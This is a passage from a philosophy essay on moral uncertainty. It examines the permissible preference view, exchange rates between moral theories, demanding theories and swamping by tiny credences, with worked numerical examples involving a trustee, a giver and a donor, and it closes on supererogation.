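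Substantive limits also include limits on exchange rates between theories, which largely determine how much a doubtful but demanding theory can require. These limits account for much of the narrowing of the trustee's options, and people with different moral views will set them differently. The permissible preference view can give a verdict only after someone has set them.

### Preference or value as the guide

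Wedgwood raises a more basic doubt about any rule of this form by questioning whether choices should be based on preferences at all. On what he calls the neo-Humean approach, a rational choice maximises expected utility, where utility measures how strongly the chooser prefers some prospects to others. He defends a neo-Aristotelian approach, on which a rational choice maximises a kind of expected objective goodness. He asks what authority preferences have to determine what we should do, and why we shouldn't sometimes resist them if we can.

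His main argument tries to show that the neo-Humean approach fails by its own standards. He starts with a deliberately silly definition, that preferring A to B means expecting more money from A. Such preferences are automatically coherent, because expected amounts of money are, but they are a hopeless guide to choice. Suppose that someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and that a ticket pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected payoff is 1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + …, or $1 + $1 + $1 + …, which is infinite. A person guided by expected money would pay any price for the ticket, and would never buy insurance that cost more than its expected payout. The definition also makes utility redundant, since expected money already measures the preferences.

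Wedgwood thinks that in ordinary English, to prefer something is either to like it more or to choose it. A person can like one option more but choose another, as when a man who likes cream in his coffee drinks it black on his doctor's orders. Decision theorists such as James Joyce instead treat preferences as judgements of desirability.

These senses give the neo-Humean a dilemma. According to Wedgwood, a rational person's likings and choices need not satisfy the coherence conditions, so there may be no utility function that fits them. Judgements of expected goodness do satisfy the conditions, but a person who relies on those judgements is choosing by goodness, and utility is as redundant as it was under the money definition.

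The question about authority is less troubling for Horton and Ross than for a neo-Humean, because the permissible preferences that favour an option need not be the chooser's own. The dilemma is harder to escape. If permissible preferences are judgements of expected goodness, and there is a correct exchange rate between the theories, then a trustee with fixed credences has only one correct set of preferences, and the view would agree with maximising expected choiceworthiness. If permissible preferences are likings or choices, some may be incoherent, and the rule cannot use those. A defender can stipulate that only coherent preferences count, but should explain why a person may not act on a harmless liking that clashes with her others.

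One possible solution is to let values shape preferences without fixing them. Makins proposes measuring an option's value under a theory by how much the chooser desires it on the supposition that the theory is true. The trustee might want the clinic very much supposing the human theory is right, and the wetland only mildly supposing the nature theory is. Both desires are hers, so she can compare their strengths even if the theories share no scale. This gives her a utility function of her own. On Horton and Ross's view, she could act on that function if it is permissible, or on any other permissible one.

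### Defining value by permissible preference

Before Horton and Ross, Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz used permissible preferences to analyse value itself. On their approach, one item is better than another if a person is required to prefer it, and the two are equally good if she is required to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if she may prefer either one to the other.

Parity is meant to explain a pattern that Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, trace to Ronald de Sousa. A student has no preference between a career in law and a career in music. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would tip the balance, but it doesn't. She prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one and still has no preference between either of them and music. Now suppose that two sets of preferences are permissible, with these strengths:

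| | Law | Better-paid law | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences that favour music | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Preferences that favour law | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |

Both sets rank the better-paid legal job above the original, so it is better. Only one set ranks music above the legal jobs, so music is on a par with each of them.

Gert's version of the analysis gave each item a range of permissible strengths of preference and counted one item as better only if its whole range lay above the other's. The ranges here are 4 to 6 for law and 4.5 to 6.5 for better-paid law. They overlap, so on Gert's analysis a rise in salary with no drawbacks wouldn't make the job better. Rabinowicz corrects this by comparing the items within each permissible ranking and checking whether all the rankings agree.

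One can accept the analysis without accepting Horton and Ross's rule for choosing. If every weight strictly between 0 and 1 is permissible, the river worth 4 is on a par with both the wetland and the clinic, yet the rule forbids choosing the river when the wetland and the clinic are both available. Choices between items on a par raise further difficulties when the outcomes are risky.

Critics of the analysis object that preferring an item involves judging it better, as it does on the definitions used by Joyce and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they are right, the analysis is circular, because it explains "better" by an attitude that already contains the idea. It is also hard to see how a preference between items on a par could then be permissible. A student who knows that law and music are on a par could prefer law only by judging it better than music, which she knows to be false,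 so her preference would contain a mistake.

Rabinowicz later revised the account to meet objections of this kind. He treats favouring as an attitude that comes in degrees and is directed at one item at a time. To prefer law to music is just to favour law more than music, which requires no thought about how the two compare. One item is better than another if it is favoured more in every permissible assignment of degrees. The student can know that the careers are on a par and still favour law to degree 6 and music to degree 5 without making a mistake.

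The revision seems to answer the charge of circularity, as long as favouring something to a certain degree isn't itself a judgement about how good it is. It also makes preferences between items transitive, since the degrees are ordered like numbers. But it brings preference close to what Wedgwood calls liking, and he denies that rational likings have to be coherent. For example, degrees of favouring don't guarantee that a person's attitudes to gambles will satisfy independence, so anyone who uses them in Horton and Ross's rule has to defend independence separately.

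### Is there only one set of preferences to have?

Dorr and colleagues argue that there is almost always a unique thing that we ought to do, want or believe. If this holds for preferences between prospects generally, the set of permissible preferences may contain only one member, and the permissible preference view would then no longer differ from rules that use a single ranking.

They start from a principle they call Comparability. Roughly, if two things are not equally good, one of them is better, and the same goes for "useful", "tasty" and any other word that allows comparisons. They think this explains why certain inferences seem so secure. For instance, if Sue's invention is useful and Lou's isn't, then Sue's is more useful. They add that a person ought to take her best option, and that exact ties for best are extremely rare. Many small factors affect how good an option is, and some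 of them vary continuously, so a tie is about as likely as two runners crossing the finishing line at exactly the same instant. It follows that there is almost always one best option, which the person ought to take.

A believer in parity will reject Comparability, and Dorr and colleagues admit that readers may take their conclusions as further reasons to reject it. They reply that philosophers mistake vagueness for parity. It may be vague whether law or music is better for the student, but that doesn't show that neither is better. They also consider the suggestion that a person ought to take an option only if it is *definitely* the best, but they see no reason why vagueness should affect what she ought to do in this way. If vagueness leaves the student unable to know which career is better, she may have a good excuse for choosing the worse one, but it may still be true that she ought to have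 chosen the other.

They apply Comparability to preferences as well. To prefer tea to coffee, they argue, is to like tea more, and the usual Irish way to say this translates word for word as "is better with me tea than coffee". If so, everyone's preferences are complete, and the student who seems to have no preference between law and music just doesn't know which she prefers. This conclusion is surprising, but it is compatible with Horton and Ross's rule, which requires only that different people's complete preferences can differ and all be permissible.

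The claim about what we ought to want is a more serious threat to Horton and Ross's rule, but Dorr and colleagues themselves supply a reply. "Ought" is weaker than "must". It makes sense to tell a driver that she may park here but ought to park somewhere else. Dorr and colleagues accept that a person ought to take her best option, but see little reason to accept that every other option is impermissible. Similarly, there might be one set of preferences that the trustee ought to have and many others that she is permitted to have. Horton and Ross's rule refers only to the preferences she is permitted to have, so it can still permit several projects.

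Someone who also accepts the analysis of value by *required* preference cannot give this reply. On that analysis, if one of two prospects is better, a person must prefer it, and if they are equally good, she must be indifferent. Comparability implies that one of these cases holds for every pair of comparable prospects. Only one attitude toward each pair, including pairs of gambles, would then be permissible, which would leave only one utility function, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. So a person who defines "better" as Gert and Rabinowicz do cannot accept both Comparability and the existence of several permissible rankings. She could weaken the definition, so that one item is better if she *ought* to prefer it, but then she could no longer infer that two items are on a par from either preference being permissible.

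Horton and Ross's rule, as they state it, concerns which options are permissible and doesn't define "better", so it can be correct even if Dorr and colleagues are right about Comparability.

### Preferences near the edge

Ginger Schultheis raises a different problem for people who think that several attitudes can be permissible. Her argument is about credences, and Darren Bradley sets it out and replies to it in *Uniqueness and Modesty* (2020). He is not the Bradley who compares sets of probabilities to committees.

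Matt and Abby are jurors in a murder trial. They have the same evidence, but Matt is confident that the defendant is innocent and Abby is confident that he is guilty. Suppose both can be rational because any credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible. Matt is unlikely to know exactly where the range ends. He is certain that 0.5 is permissible, but not that 0.3 is. Schultheis argues that he would be irrational to adopt a credence that might be impermissible when he could adopt one that he is certain is permissible. So a credence of 0.3 is irrational after all. The same argument applies to any other range, so it seems to show that no range of credences is permissible.

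The same argument applies to the trustee. Suppose the permissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, but she is certain only that those from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible. If her credence in the nature theory is 0.65, the clinic ranks first only at weights of 0.35 or less, all of which she is unsure about. Someone persuaded by Schultheis would say that such preferences are irrational, and the case for permitting the clinic would then fail.

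Bradley's preferred reply is that Matt should never be certain that any credence is permissible. Matt may have misjudged what the evidence supports, or have unknowingly taken a drug that disrupts his reasoning. If he is not certain that 0.5 is permissible either, then 0.3 no longer compares badly with an option that is beyond doubt. If rational people instead have infallible access to the principles of rationality, then Matt should also be certain about the edges of the permissible range, and would know that 0.3 is permissible. Bradley thinks that the objection works only if Matt is certain about the middle of the range but unsure about its edges, and that this combination is unmotivated.

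Bradley's preferred reply answers the argument as he states it, but not a slightly different version. Even if the trustee is certain of nothing, she may be 95 per cent confident that a weight of 0.5 is permissible and only 60 per cent confident about 0.35. If she should have the preferences that are most likely to be permissible, she should still avoid the edge. A defender of permissible preferences has to reject this stronger principle, and there is some reason to do so. A person who adjusts what she cares about to make it as likely as possible to be permissible seems to care about permissibility itself, when she should care about wetlands and villagers.

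The edge objection also has a simpler answer on the moral version of Horton and Ross's view, because the trustee doesn't have to hold the preferences that make the clinic permissible. Her doubts about a weight of 0.35 may make it unwise for her to adopt that weight, but they don't change the moral standard unless the standard depends on her beliefs. The objection is more serious for rational permissibility, where a person's doubts about her own attitudes are more plausibly relevant.

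Schultheis also thinks the idea that several attitudes are permissible is attractive because ordinary people cannot be expected to find a single correct one. Her opponents lose this advantage if they assume that people know exactly which attitudes are permissible. Bradley answers that several attitudes are permissible because of what rationality requires, not because of human weakness. The same is true of many preferences. A flawless reasoner could prefer music to law, or law to music, and it would be strange to call either preference a mistake.

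Bradley leans towards the view that evidence always supports a unique credence. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* also favours uniqueness, but acknowledges that a single case with several rational attitudes would refute it. Uniqueness about preferences looks even harder to defend, because two students can prefer different careers without disagreeing about any fact, unlike two jurors who disagree about guilt, one of whom must be wrong.

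### Not knowing the standard

The trustee may be unsure about the whole standard, not just its edges. Suppose she again has a credence of 0.65 in the nature theory, but doesn't know whether the permissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.7 or only from 0.45 to 0.55. The clinic is permissible only on the wider range.

She could try applying the rule again, treating the two standards as she treated the two theories. She would then need permissible preferences about how to act when the standards disagree, and a further standard for judging which of those preferences are permissible. If she is unsure about that standard too, the process starts again. Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, counts this kind of potentially endless regress among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

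In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, Risberg considers a person who says that she doesn't know what she ought to do, and then asks what she ought to do now. It isn't clear what she is asking, since she has just said that she doesn't know what she ought to do.

The most direct reply is to stop at the first step. The rule states what makes an option permissible, and the clinic can be permissible even if the trustee cannot tell that it is. Likewise, expected utility theory can apply to people who have never heard of it, or who doubt it, without a further theory. But if ignorance of the standard doesn't affect what is permissible, a critic can ask why ignorance of the true evaluative theory should. The philosophers who think that only the true theory matters stop one step earlier, for much the same reason.

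A defender of the rule can answer that the two kinds of ignorance concern different things. The nature theory and the human theory describe what is valuable, while the standard describes how a person may care about options when she doesn't know which theory is right. She can be required to take her doubts about value into account without facing a further requirement for each doubt about that requirement. This answer is harder to give for someone who accepts Gert and Rabinowicz's analysis, on which a theory of value is already a theory of which preferences are permissible. Such a defender has to distinguish the preferences permissible for someone who knows the true theory from those permissible for someone who doesn't.

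The trustee can often avoid the problem. With her credence of 0.65, the wetland ranks first at every weight from 0.35 upwards, so it is permissible on both standards she is considering. Whenever one range lies inside another, any option permissible on the narrower range is also permissible on the wider one, so she can safely follow the narrower one.

But she shouldn't make this a general policy. If she gives even a little credence to the view that only a weight of 0.5 is permissible, playing safe means always acting on that weight. She would then make the same choices as someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate, and would lose the freedom that the permissible preference view is supposed to allow her.

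## Weighing a doubtful but demanding theory

Exchange rates matter most to a person who has some credence in a very demanding moral theory. Suppose she can make a gift that does others 10 units of good and leaves her 1 unit worse off. She has a credence of 0.2 in a demanding theory that counts everyone's good equally, so that giving is worth 10 − 1 = 9 compared with keeping the money. She has a credence of 0.8 in a moderate theory that lets her count others' good at one twentieth of her own. On that theory, giving is worth 10/20 − 1 = −0.5, so keeping the money is slightly better.

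At an exchange rate of 1 between the theories, the expected value of giving is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness must therefore give, even though she thinks keeping the money is four times as likely to be the better choice.

Other numbers would usually lead to the same result. On the moderate theory, giving can be worse than keeping the money by at most what the giver loses, which is 1 unit here, while on the demanding theory there is no limit to how much better giving can be. So when gifts do a lot of good, much more is at stake on the demanding theory, and a small credence in it is enough to require giving. At an exchange rate of 1, she must give if her credence in the demanding theory is above 0.5/9.5, or about 5 per cent.

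The sacrifice can also be large. Suppose she has 100 units to give or keep, and the good each unit does others falls steadily from 30 for the first to 0 for the last. At an exchange rate of 1, a unit of others' good has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/20 = 0.24, while a unit of her own good is worth 1 on both theories. She should keep giving until the next unit would do others less than 1/0.24, or about 4.2, units of good.

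| What she goes by | Good done by the last unit worth giving | Units given |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate theory alone | 20 | 33 |
| Both theories, exchange rate 1 | 4.2 | 86 |
| Demanding theory alone | 1 | 97 |

She gives nearly as much as she would if she were certain of the demanding theory. Becoming more doubtful about it doesn't reduce the amount much. If her credence falls from 0.2 to 0.1, she should still give about 77 units.

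### Whether the demands are a fault

Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply that these demands are correct. Suppose a walker sees something floating in a pond. She thinks it is 80 per cent likely to be a doll and 20 per cent likely to be a drowning child, and wading in would ruin her shoes. Few people would say she may walk on because it is probably a doll. If a 20 per cent chance that a child is drowning can require a sacrifice, a 20 per cent chance that distant strangers matter as much as she does should be able to require one too.

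They can add that the objection counts the theory's demandingness twice. Many people reject the theory because it asks so much of them, and that is partly why the giver's credence in it is only 0.2. She has already lowered her credence because the theory is demanding, so she cannot object on the same ground when the remaining 0.2 affects what she ought to do.

The comparison with the pond is weaker than it looks. The walker knows how much a child's life matters compared with a pair of shoes, and is unsure only which of them is at stake. The giver has to compare how much giving matters if the demanding theory is true with how much keeping matters if the moderate theory is true. The pond case involves no such comparison, so it can't show that the right exchange rate is 1. The point about double counting is better, but the giver's complaint isn't only about the demanding theory. She can also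 object to a rule under which halving her credence in that theory reduces her gift by only about a tenth.

On the permissible preference view, the dispute is about which exchange rates are permissible. If we hold the moderate theory's values fixed and multiply the demanding theory's by a factor k, the expected utility of giving is 0.2 × 9k − 0.4 = 1.8k − 0.4, compared with 0 for keeping the money. Keeping is best only if k is below 0.4/1.8, or about 0.22. If some permissible preferences have a factor that low, the giver may keep the money. Otherwise she has to give, as the rival rule requires at an exchange rate of 1.

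The weights in the trustee's case show that the view could easily fail to help the giver. A weight of w on one theory and 1 − w on the other amounts to a factor of w/(1 − w), so weights from 0.3 to 0.7 correspond to factors from about 0.43 to 2.3. All of these are too high for keeping the money to be best, so the giver would have to give it away, even though the same range leaves the trustee free to fund either a wetland or a clinic.

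Horton and Ross write that their view solves the problem of excessive demands, but neither their abstract nor the ANU talk summary gives a range of exchange rates that would do so. The rule solves the problem only if we add the moral claim that a person may scale the demanding theory's stakes down to less than a quarter. Someone who thinks the demands are correct could accept the rule and deny that claim.

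Suppose the claim is true and every factor from 0.05 to 1 is permissible. The person with 100 units may then give any amount from about 46 units, which is best at a factor of 0.05, to 86, which is best at a factor of 1. Even the smallest permissible gift is larger than the 33 units that the moderate theory favours, so the demanding theory still raises the minimum she must give. What she may do also depends on her credence in the demanding theory. With the original gift, she may keep the money until that credence reaches about 0.53, after which giving is best at every permissible factor.

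### Comparing value across theories

The exchange rate of 1 in the gift case is only an assumption. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* illustrates the general difficulty using one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each gives one of them no value. Averaging the theories' values would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

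Makins calls this the reference problem and distinguishes it from the scale problem, which arose for the lottery winner. The scale problem remains even if theories measure the same thing. A person might be certain that a health service should give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, but unsure how much. Each version of her view would still have an arbitrary unit. The giver is in this position, since both of her theories are about people's good.

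Several philosophers have tried to find a common unit in something the theories agree on. In 2006, Jacob Ross looked for two outcomes whose difference in value the theories don't dispute, and used that difference as the unit for both. Christian Tarsney looks for a source of value that both theories treat alike.

The giver can find two such sources, and they lead to opposite verdicts. If she assumes that her own good matters equally on both theories, the factor is 1 and she should give. If she instead assumes that strangers' good matters equally on both, the moderate theory counts her own good twenty times as much as theirs, rather than discounting theirs. The factor is then 1/20, and she should keep the money.

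Ted Lockhart proposed a structural method that rescales every theory so that the best and worst options in the choice at hand are the same distance apart. Before rescaling, that distance is 9 on the demanding theory and 0.5 on the moderate one, so Lockhart's factor is 0.5/9, or about 0.056.

| Common measure | Factor k | Expected advantage of giving |
|---|---|---|
| The giver's own good | 1 | +1.4 |
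| Strangers' good | 0.05 | −0.31 |
| Range of value in this choice | 0.056 | −0.3 |

Lockhart's method relieves the giver but has a serious drawback. When there are only two options, it assigns equal stakes to every theory that ranks one above the other, so it always favours the more probable side. A person who is 51 per cent confident that a trivial pleasure is permissible could ignore a 49 per cent chance that it is gravely wrong.

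Andrew Sepielli suggested a method that uses ratios. If two theories agree that the step from x to y is, say, twice as large as the step from y to z, he treats each step as the same size on both theories. The gift case is a problem for this method too. The theories agree about every ratio between amounts of the giver's own good, which implies a factor of 1, but they also agree about every ratio between amounts of strangers' good, which implies a conflicting factor of 1/20.

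William MacAskill answers that amounts of choiceworthiness exist independently of any scale, as amounts of electric charge do. One object has more charge than another whether physicists measure it in coulombs or in some other unit. If he is right, there is a correct exchange rate, though the giver may have no idea what it is.

She might then try to average over the possible rates. Suppose she thinks the factor is equally likely to be 1 or 1/20. The average factor is 0.525, which gives the gift an expected value of 1.8 × 0.525 − 0.4 = 0.545, so she should give. But she could just as well hold the demanding theory's values fixed and multiply the moderate theory's by 1 or 20. The average factor is then 10.5, and the gift has an expected value of 1.8 − 0.4 × 10.5 = −2.4, so she should keep the money. Her uncertainty is the same in both calculations. To average over exchange rates, she needs to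 know which theory's unit stays fixed when the rate changes, and she lacks that kind of information.

The permissible preference view avoids this averaging because each permissible utility function has its own exchange rate. If rates of 1 and 1/20 are both permissible, one function ranks giving first and another ranks keeping first, so the giver may do either, even if no rate is correct.

The view still needs an account of which rates are allowed. If all of them are allowed, the giver's credences have almost no influence, as happened with the trustee's. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* raises a similar worry about Levi's test. If the set of permissible functions pools those of all the theories a person takes seriously, an option is permissible if it is best according to any of those theories, however unlikely that theory is.

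The same paper suggests one limit. Suppose two theories agree on what self-realisation contributes to the value of an outcome, but only one of them also counts happiness. Suppose also that self-realisation contributes an indefinite amount, anywhere from 2 to 4 units, and that happiness adds 1. An outcome with both goods is then worth 3 to 5 units on the theory that counts happiness and 2 to 4 on the other. The ranges overlap, but the outcome must be worth more if happiness counts, because self-realisation contributes the same amount on both theories. It would therefore be a mistake to combine a value of 3 on the theory that counts happiness with a value of 4 on the theory that doesn't.

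Under this limit, the giver's options depend on how she understands the moderate theory. If it agrees with the demanding theory about how much her own life matters but discounts the lives of strangers, only a factor of 1 respects the agreement, and she must give. If it agrees about strangers but adds a special concern for her own life, only a factor of 1/20 respects the agreement, and she may keep the money. The two versions rank all her options the same way, so she cannot tell from their verdicts which one she believes. A person who is torn between them, or who thinks there is no fact about which is the real moderate theory, has the strongest case for treating a range of rates as permissible.

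### Where an exchange rate could come from

Stefan Riedener holds that facts about what a person ought to do when uncertain determine how theories compare, whereas most philosophers expect to work out what she ought to do from the comparisons. If those facts fit together well enough and respect whatever the theories agree on, one can represent them as instructions to maximise expected value and read off the exchange rate between the theories.

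Suppose good reasoning about moral uncertainty shows that the giver, with her credences of 0.2 and 0.8, ought to be indifferent about a gift that costs her 1 and does others 8 units of good. The gift is worth +7 on the demanding theory and 8/20 − 1 = −0.6 on the moderate theory. If k is the factor that puts the demanding theory's values on the moderate theory's scale, indifference requires 0.2 × 7k = 0.8 × 0.6, so k is about 0.34. She can use the same k to assess other gifts, and it implies that making the original gift, which does 10 units of good, is better than not making it. If her credence in the demanding theory rose to 0.5, the same would be true of every gift that did more than about 3.4 units of good for each unit it cost her.

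Riedener's proposal explains what an exchange rate is, but it cannot settle the dispute about demands, because we have to know what the giver ought to do in at least one uncertain choice before we can derive a rate. People who find the demands excessive will start from a different choice and derive a lower rate.

The proposal fits the permissible preference view quite well. Both treat an exchange rate as a summary of attitudes to uncertain choices, and they differ in practice only if good reasoning leaves some of those choices open. If the giver ought to be indifferent at exactly 8 units, there is one factor, but if she may be indifferent anywhere between 5 and 15, there is a range of factors from about 0.07 to 0.8, and she may either make the original gift or keep the money.

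Jennifer Carr tries to do without comparisons between theories. In her 2020 article *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, a person divides her credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy her options are, without asking which theory each hypothesis belongs to. An option's expected value is then the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by her credence that it is the true one. In the gift case, the giver might have a credence of 0.2 that giving is 9 units better than keeping and 0.8 that it is half a unit worse, which again gives +1.4. She no longer has two theories to compare, but she still needs a reason for measuring both values in the same unit.

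Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, makes this point against Carr. A man is unsure whether to eat fish because he trusts both Peter Singer and the earlier moral philosopher W. D. Ross, and they disagree. He finds a blog where Singer recommends maximising the expected value of one function, and a manuscript where Ross recommends another. The man can ignore their theories and divide his credence between the two functions, but he has no justification for averaging them because he has no reason to think the functions share a unit.

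Aboodi argues that a second diner, Inti, does have one. Her doubts about fish come from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her compared with human matters, but this intuition also seems to her to be a prejudice in favour of her own species. She first supposes that the intuition is sound, and rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, on a scale where a morally neutral act is 0. She then supposes that the intuition is mistaken and keeps the same unit. The frustration of going without the fish is as bad as before, so avoiding it stays at −1, but eating it drops to −6. Her credence in each hypothesis is 0.5, so avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it has one of −2.5, which means she should avoid it.

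Inti can compare the two hypotheses because she built both with the same unit in mind. Aboodi adds that the comparison would be just as sound if Inti called them theories. If so, the source of her doubts matters far more than whether she avoids talk of theories. Carr's approach and a direct comparison between theories would both work for Inti, but neither works for the man with two experts.

Eating the fish would be best for Inti if she could scale the second hypothesis's stakes by less than 0.4. If permissible preferences have to fit the exchange rate that her evidence supports, she isn't allowed to do this, and the permissible preference view is as demanding for her as expected choiceworthiness is. The man with two experts has no such evidence, so he may have several permissible rates and be free to eat. It seems odd that he should have this freedom because his doubts come from other people.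 A defender could answer that Inti's evidence shows how bad eating the fish might be but doesn't determine how much she must care about it. That answer gives her some freedom, but it separates preferences from judgements of value, which not all decision theorists would accept.

Makins accepts that separation. He takes the strength of the giver's desire for an option on the supposition that a given theory is true, and weights it by her credence in that theory. He then adds up the results across theories and favours the option with the highest total. Her desires need not match a theory's values, even on the supposition that the theory is true. Makins thinks that people form their overall preferences by compromising between moral commitments and self-interest, and that rationality, in the sense of serving one's ends, doesn't dictate how they compromise.

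Suppose the giver keeps the moderate theory's values as her own, so that she wants to keep the money with a strength of 0.5 if that theory is true. If her desire to give, supposing the demanding theory is true, has a strength of 1.5, then giving has an expected desirability of 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1, and she should keep the money. If the strength is 3, the result is +0.2 and she should give. Giving and keeping are equally desirable when the strength is 2.

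Richard Bradley thinks comparisons of this kind involve a confusion. He treats a supposition as a standpoint from which a person evaluates things. She can compare two options from the same standpoint, but she can't compare an option evaluated from one standpoint with an option evaluated from another. Makins replies that people easily make such comparisons with beliefs. It makes sense to ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than active tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. Similarly, someone can find a trip to the beach attractive if the day is sunny and unattractive if it is rainy. The reply shows that the comparisons are meaningful. But the verdict depends on how strong the giver's desire to give is on the supposition of a theory she rejects, and she may still find it hard to say whether that strength is 1.5 or 3.

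Makins's rule uses one set of desires for each person, and so one exchange rate. A generous woman whose desires fully match the demanding theory has to give, while a selfish neighbour with the same credences may keep the money. Makins can accept this because his rule concerns rationality, and he allows that the neighbour may deserve moral criticism. The moral version of the permissible preference view treats the two women alike, whatever they want. Both may keep the money if a factor of 0.15 is morally permissible, and both must give if no factor below 0.5 is.

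### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Makins uses "swamping" for a more extreme form of the giver's problem, in which a theory determines what someone does because its stakes are so large, even though she is almost certain it is false. He regards swamping as inseparable from sensitivity to stakes. Any rule that lets a small risk of a grave wrong outweigh a slightly tastier meal can also let a tiny risk of a vastly greater wrong outweigh everything else.

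Suppose a donor can pay for bed nets or for an insect refuge. On every theory she finds plausible, the nets are 10 units better. She also has a credence of 0.0001 in a theory on which each insect counts as much as a person. The refuge would save a million insects, worth 1,000,000 units on that theory. At an exchange rate of 1 between the theories' units, the refuge has an expected advantage of 0.0001 × 1,000,000 − 0.9999 × 10, or about 90. Farming, driving and gardening also kill insects, so the same theory could determine most of what she does.

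The nets are best only if she scales the insect theory's stakes by less than about 0.1. A range of permissible factors from 0.05 to 1 would allow this. But if the refuge saved a billion insects, she would need a factor below 0.0001, which this range excludes. However low the floor is, some theory has stakes so large that the nets wouldn't be best even at the lowest permissible factor. So under the permissible preference view with a fixed floor on exchange rates, a theory in which she has only a tiny credence can still determine her choice.

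If she set no floor on the factor, then for any finite stakes some positive factor would be small enough to make the nets best. But this would also let someone who is nearly certain of a demanding theory shrink its stakes until they hardly matter, which is far too permissive for a moral standard.

A better limit would let the floor depend on the size of each theory's stakes. For each theory, the donor could find the difference in value between the best and worst things she could do in her lifetime, then scale the theories so that these differences are equal. This applies Lockhart's idea to a whole life instead of a single choice, so it still distinguishes grave wrongs from small ones within each theory. If the lifetime range on the plausible theories is 1,000 units, the nets' advantage of 10 is 1 per cent of it. The insect theory can have at most its whole range at stake, which counts for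 only 0.01 per cent of that range after weighting by a credence of 0.0001, so it cannot overturn a preference for the nets.

If this scaling is permissible, the nets are permissible no matter how many insects the refuge would save. The moral standard can still forbid any further shrinking, so a demanding theory with a high credence keeps its influence. When the lifetime ranges are equal in size, a theory's influence is roughly proportional to its credence. The method is somewhat arbitrary, since a person's lifetime range depends on how rich and powerful she is, and it doesn't define a scale for a theory on which there is no limit to what she could do.

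If the original exchange rate of 1 is also permissible, the donor may still follow the insect theory and fund the refuge, but she doesn't have to. Anyone who thinks it wrong to divert money from bed nets because of a credence of 0.0001 needs an upper limit on exchange rates as well, and that limit must also fall as a theory's stakes rise.

Bounded utilities would do both jobs. Suppose that every permissible utility function keeps the utility of every outcome, on any theory, between −1,000 and 1,000, on the scale where funding the nets is better by 10. The insect theory can then contribute a difference of at most 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.2, so the donor must fund the nets. Makins mentions in a note that bounded utilities might work against swamping, but prefers to avoid the contested issues they raise.

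One such issue is that an upper bound can change how the donor ranks gambles. With a bound of 1,000, saving a million insects might have a utility of 999 and saving a billion a utility of 999.9. On the supposition that the insect theory is true, the donor would prefer saving a million for certain to a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion, because 0.99 × 999.9 is only about 990. Yet the gamble saves 990 times as many insects on average. If the insect theory ranks gambles by expected value and her other theories are indifferent to insects, her preference goes against the only theory that favours either option. Multiplying all of the theory's values by one small factor avoids this problem, because it preserves every comparison within the theory.

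Makins's own solution is to let a person's commitment to a theory depend on what the theory claims. If the donor would not care much about the insect theory's claims even supposing they were true, her desires stay weak enough that she prefers the nets. Swamping can still happen to someone with extreme desires, but no longer to everyone who gives a little credence to a high-stakes theory. Makins sees nothing wrong with swamping in the case of extreme desires, since that person is getting what she wants by her own standards.

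This defends the donor's rationality well but her morals poorly. Makins grants that one should be willing to do whatever is morally right. If insects did count as people do, it would be monstrous to be only mildly moved by the deaths of a million of them. But a low exchange rate need not involve such indifference. If the donor became certain of the insect theory, she would make exactly the choices it favours, whatever factor she had applied to it, because she would have no other theory to trade it against. The factor affects only how she trades the theories' concerns against each other while she is unsure. It is much easier to believe that morality leaves people some freedom over those trades than that it lets them care little about what they are sure is a catastrophe.

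Infinite stakes need a different treatment, since infinity multiplied by any positive factor is still infinite. Makins points out that if an option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, its expected value is undefined. The permissible preference view excludes such cases, as long as permissible preferences must have a utility function. An infinite reward would violate the continuity condition, because any lottery with a chance of winning it, however small, would be better than the nets. A person may believe that a theory with infinite stakes could be true, but to be permissible, her preferences must give its rewards finite utility. How large that utility may be again depends on which exchange rates are permissible.

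## Morally permissible choices that are not the best

A giver who is morally permitted to keep some of her money is also permitted to give it away, and most people would think better of her if she did. Such a gift is supererogatory, meaning that it is better than morality requires. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz also lists enduring an injury to save a life, doing a favour and granting forgiveness as examples.

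It is hard to explain how a choice can be morally permissible without being the best. Muñoz considers the principle that a person must take whichever option she has most reason to take. If that is true, anything less than the best is wrong, and nobody can do better than she has to. If every option above some baseline of decency were permissible instead, a person could permissibly choose something needlessly bad.

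Harman (2015), in *Morality within the realm of the morally permissible*, asks whether a person can face two morally permissible options of which one is morally better. Those who answer no think either that she must always do the morally best thing, or that her permissible options never differ morally. Fritts and Miller (2021), in *Must we be perfect?*, defend the first view. They argue that the main ethical systems have little room for supererogation (doing more good than morality requires), that support for it comes mostly from intuitions undercut by other evidence, and that a theory without it is simpler. They also appeal to an intuition that what is good and what we ought to do are connected. Both sides therefore rely on intuitions, and a thoughtful person may have some credence in each.

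Maximising expected choiceworthiness permits only the top-ranked option, so two options are both permissible only if they tie exactly for first place. This holds even if the person choosing is nearly certain that morality leaves her a choice.

### Losing your legs to save five strangers

In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a runaway trolley heading for five strangers. A bystander can stop it only by putting her legs in its path and losing them. She is confident in a common-sense theory on which the sacrifice is supererogatory, but she also has some credence in a demanding theory on which refusing would be seriously wrong. What she should do depends on how the common-sense theory ranks the two options when all her reasons are counted, including her reasons to look after herself.

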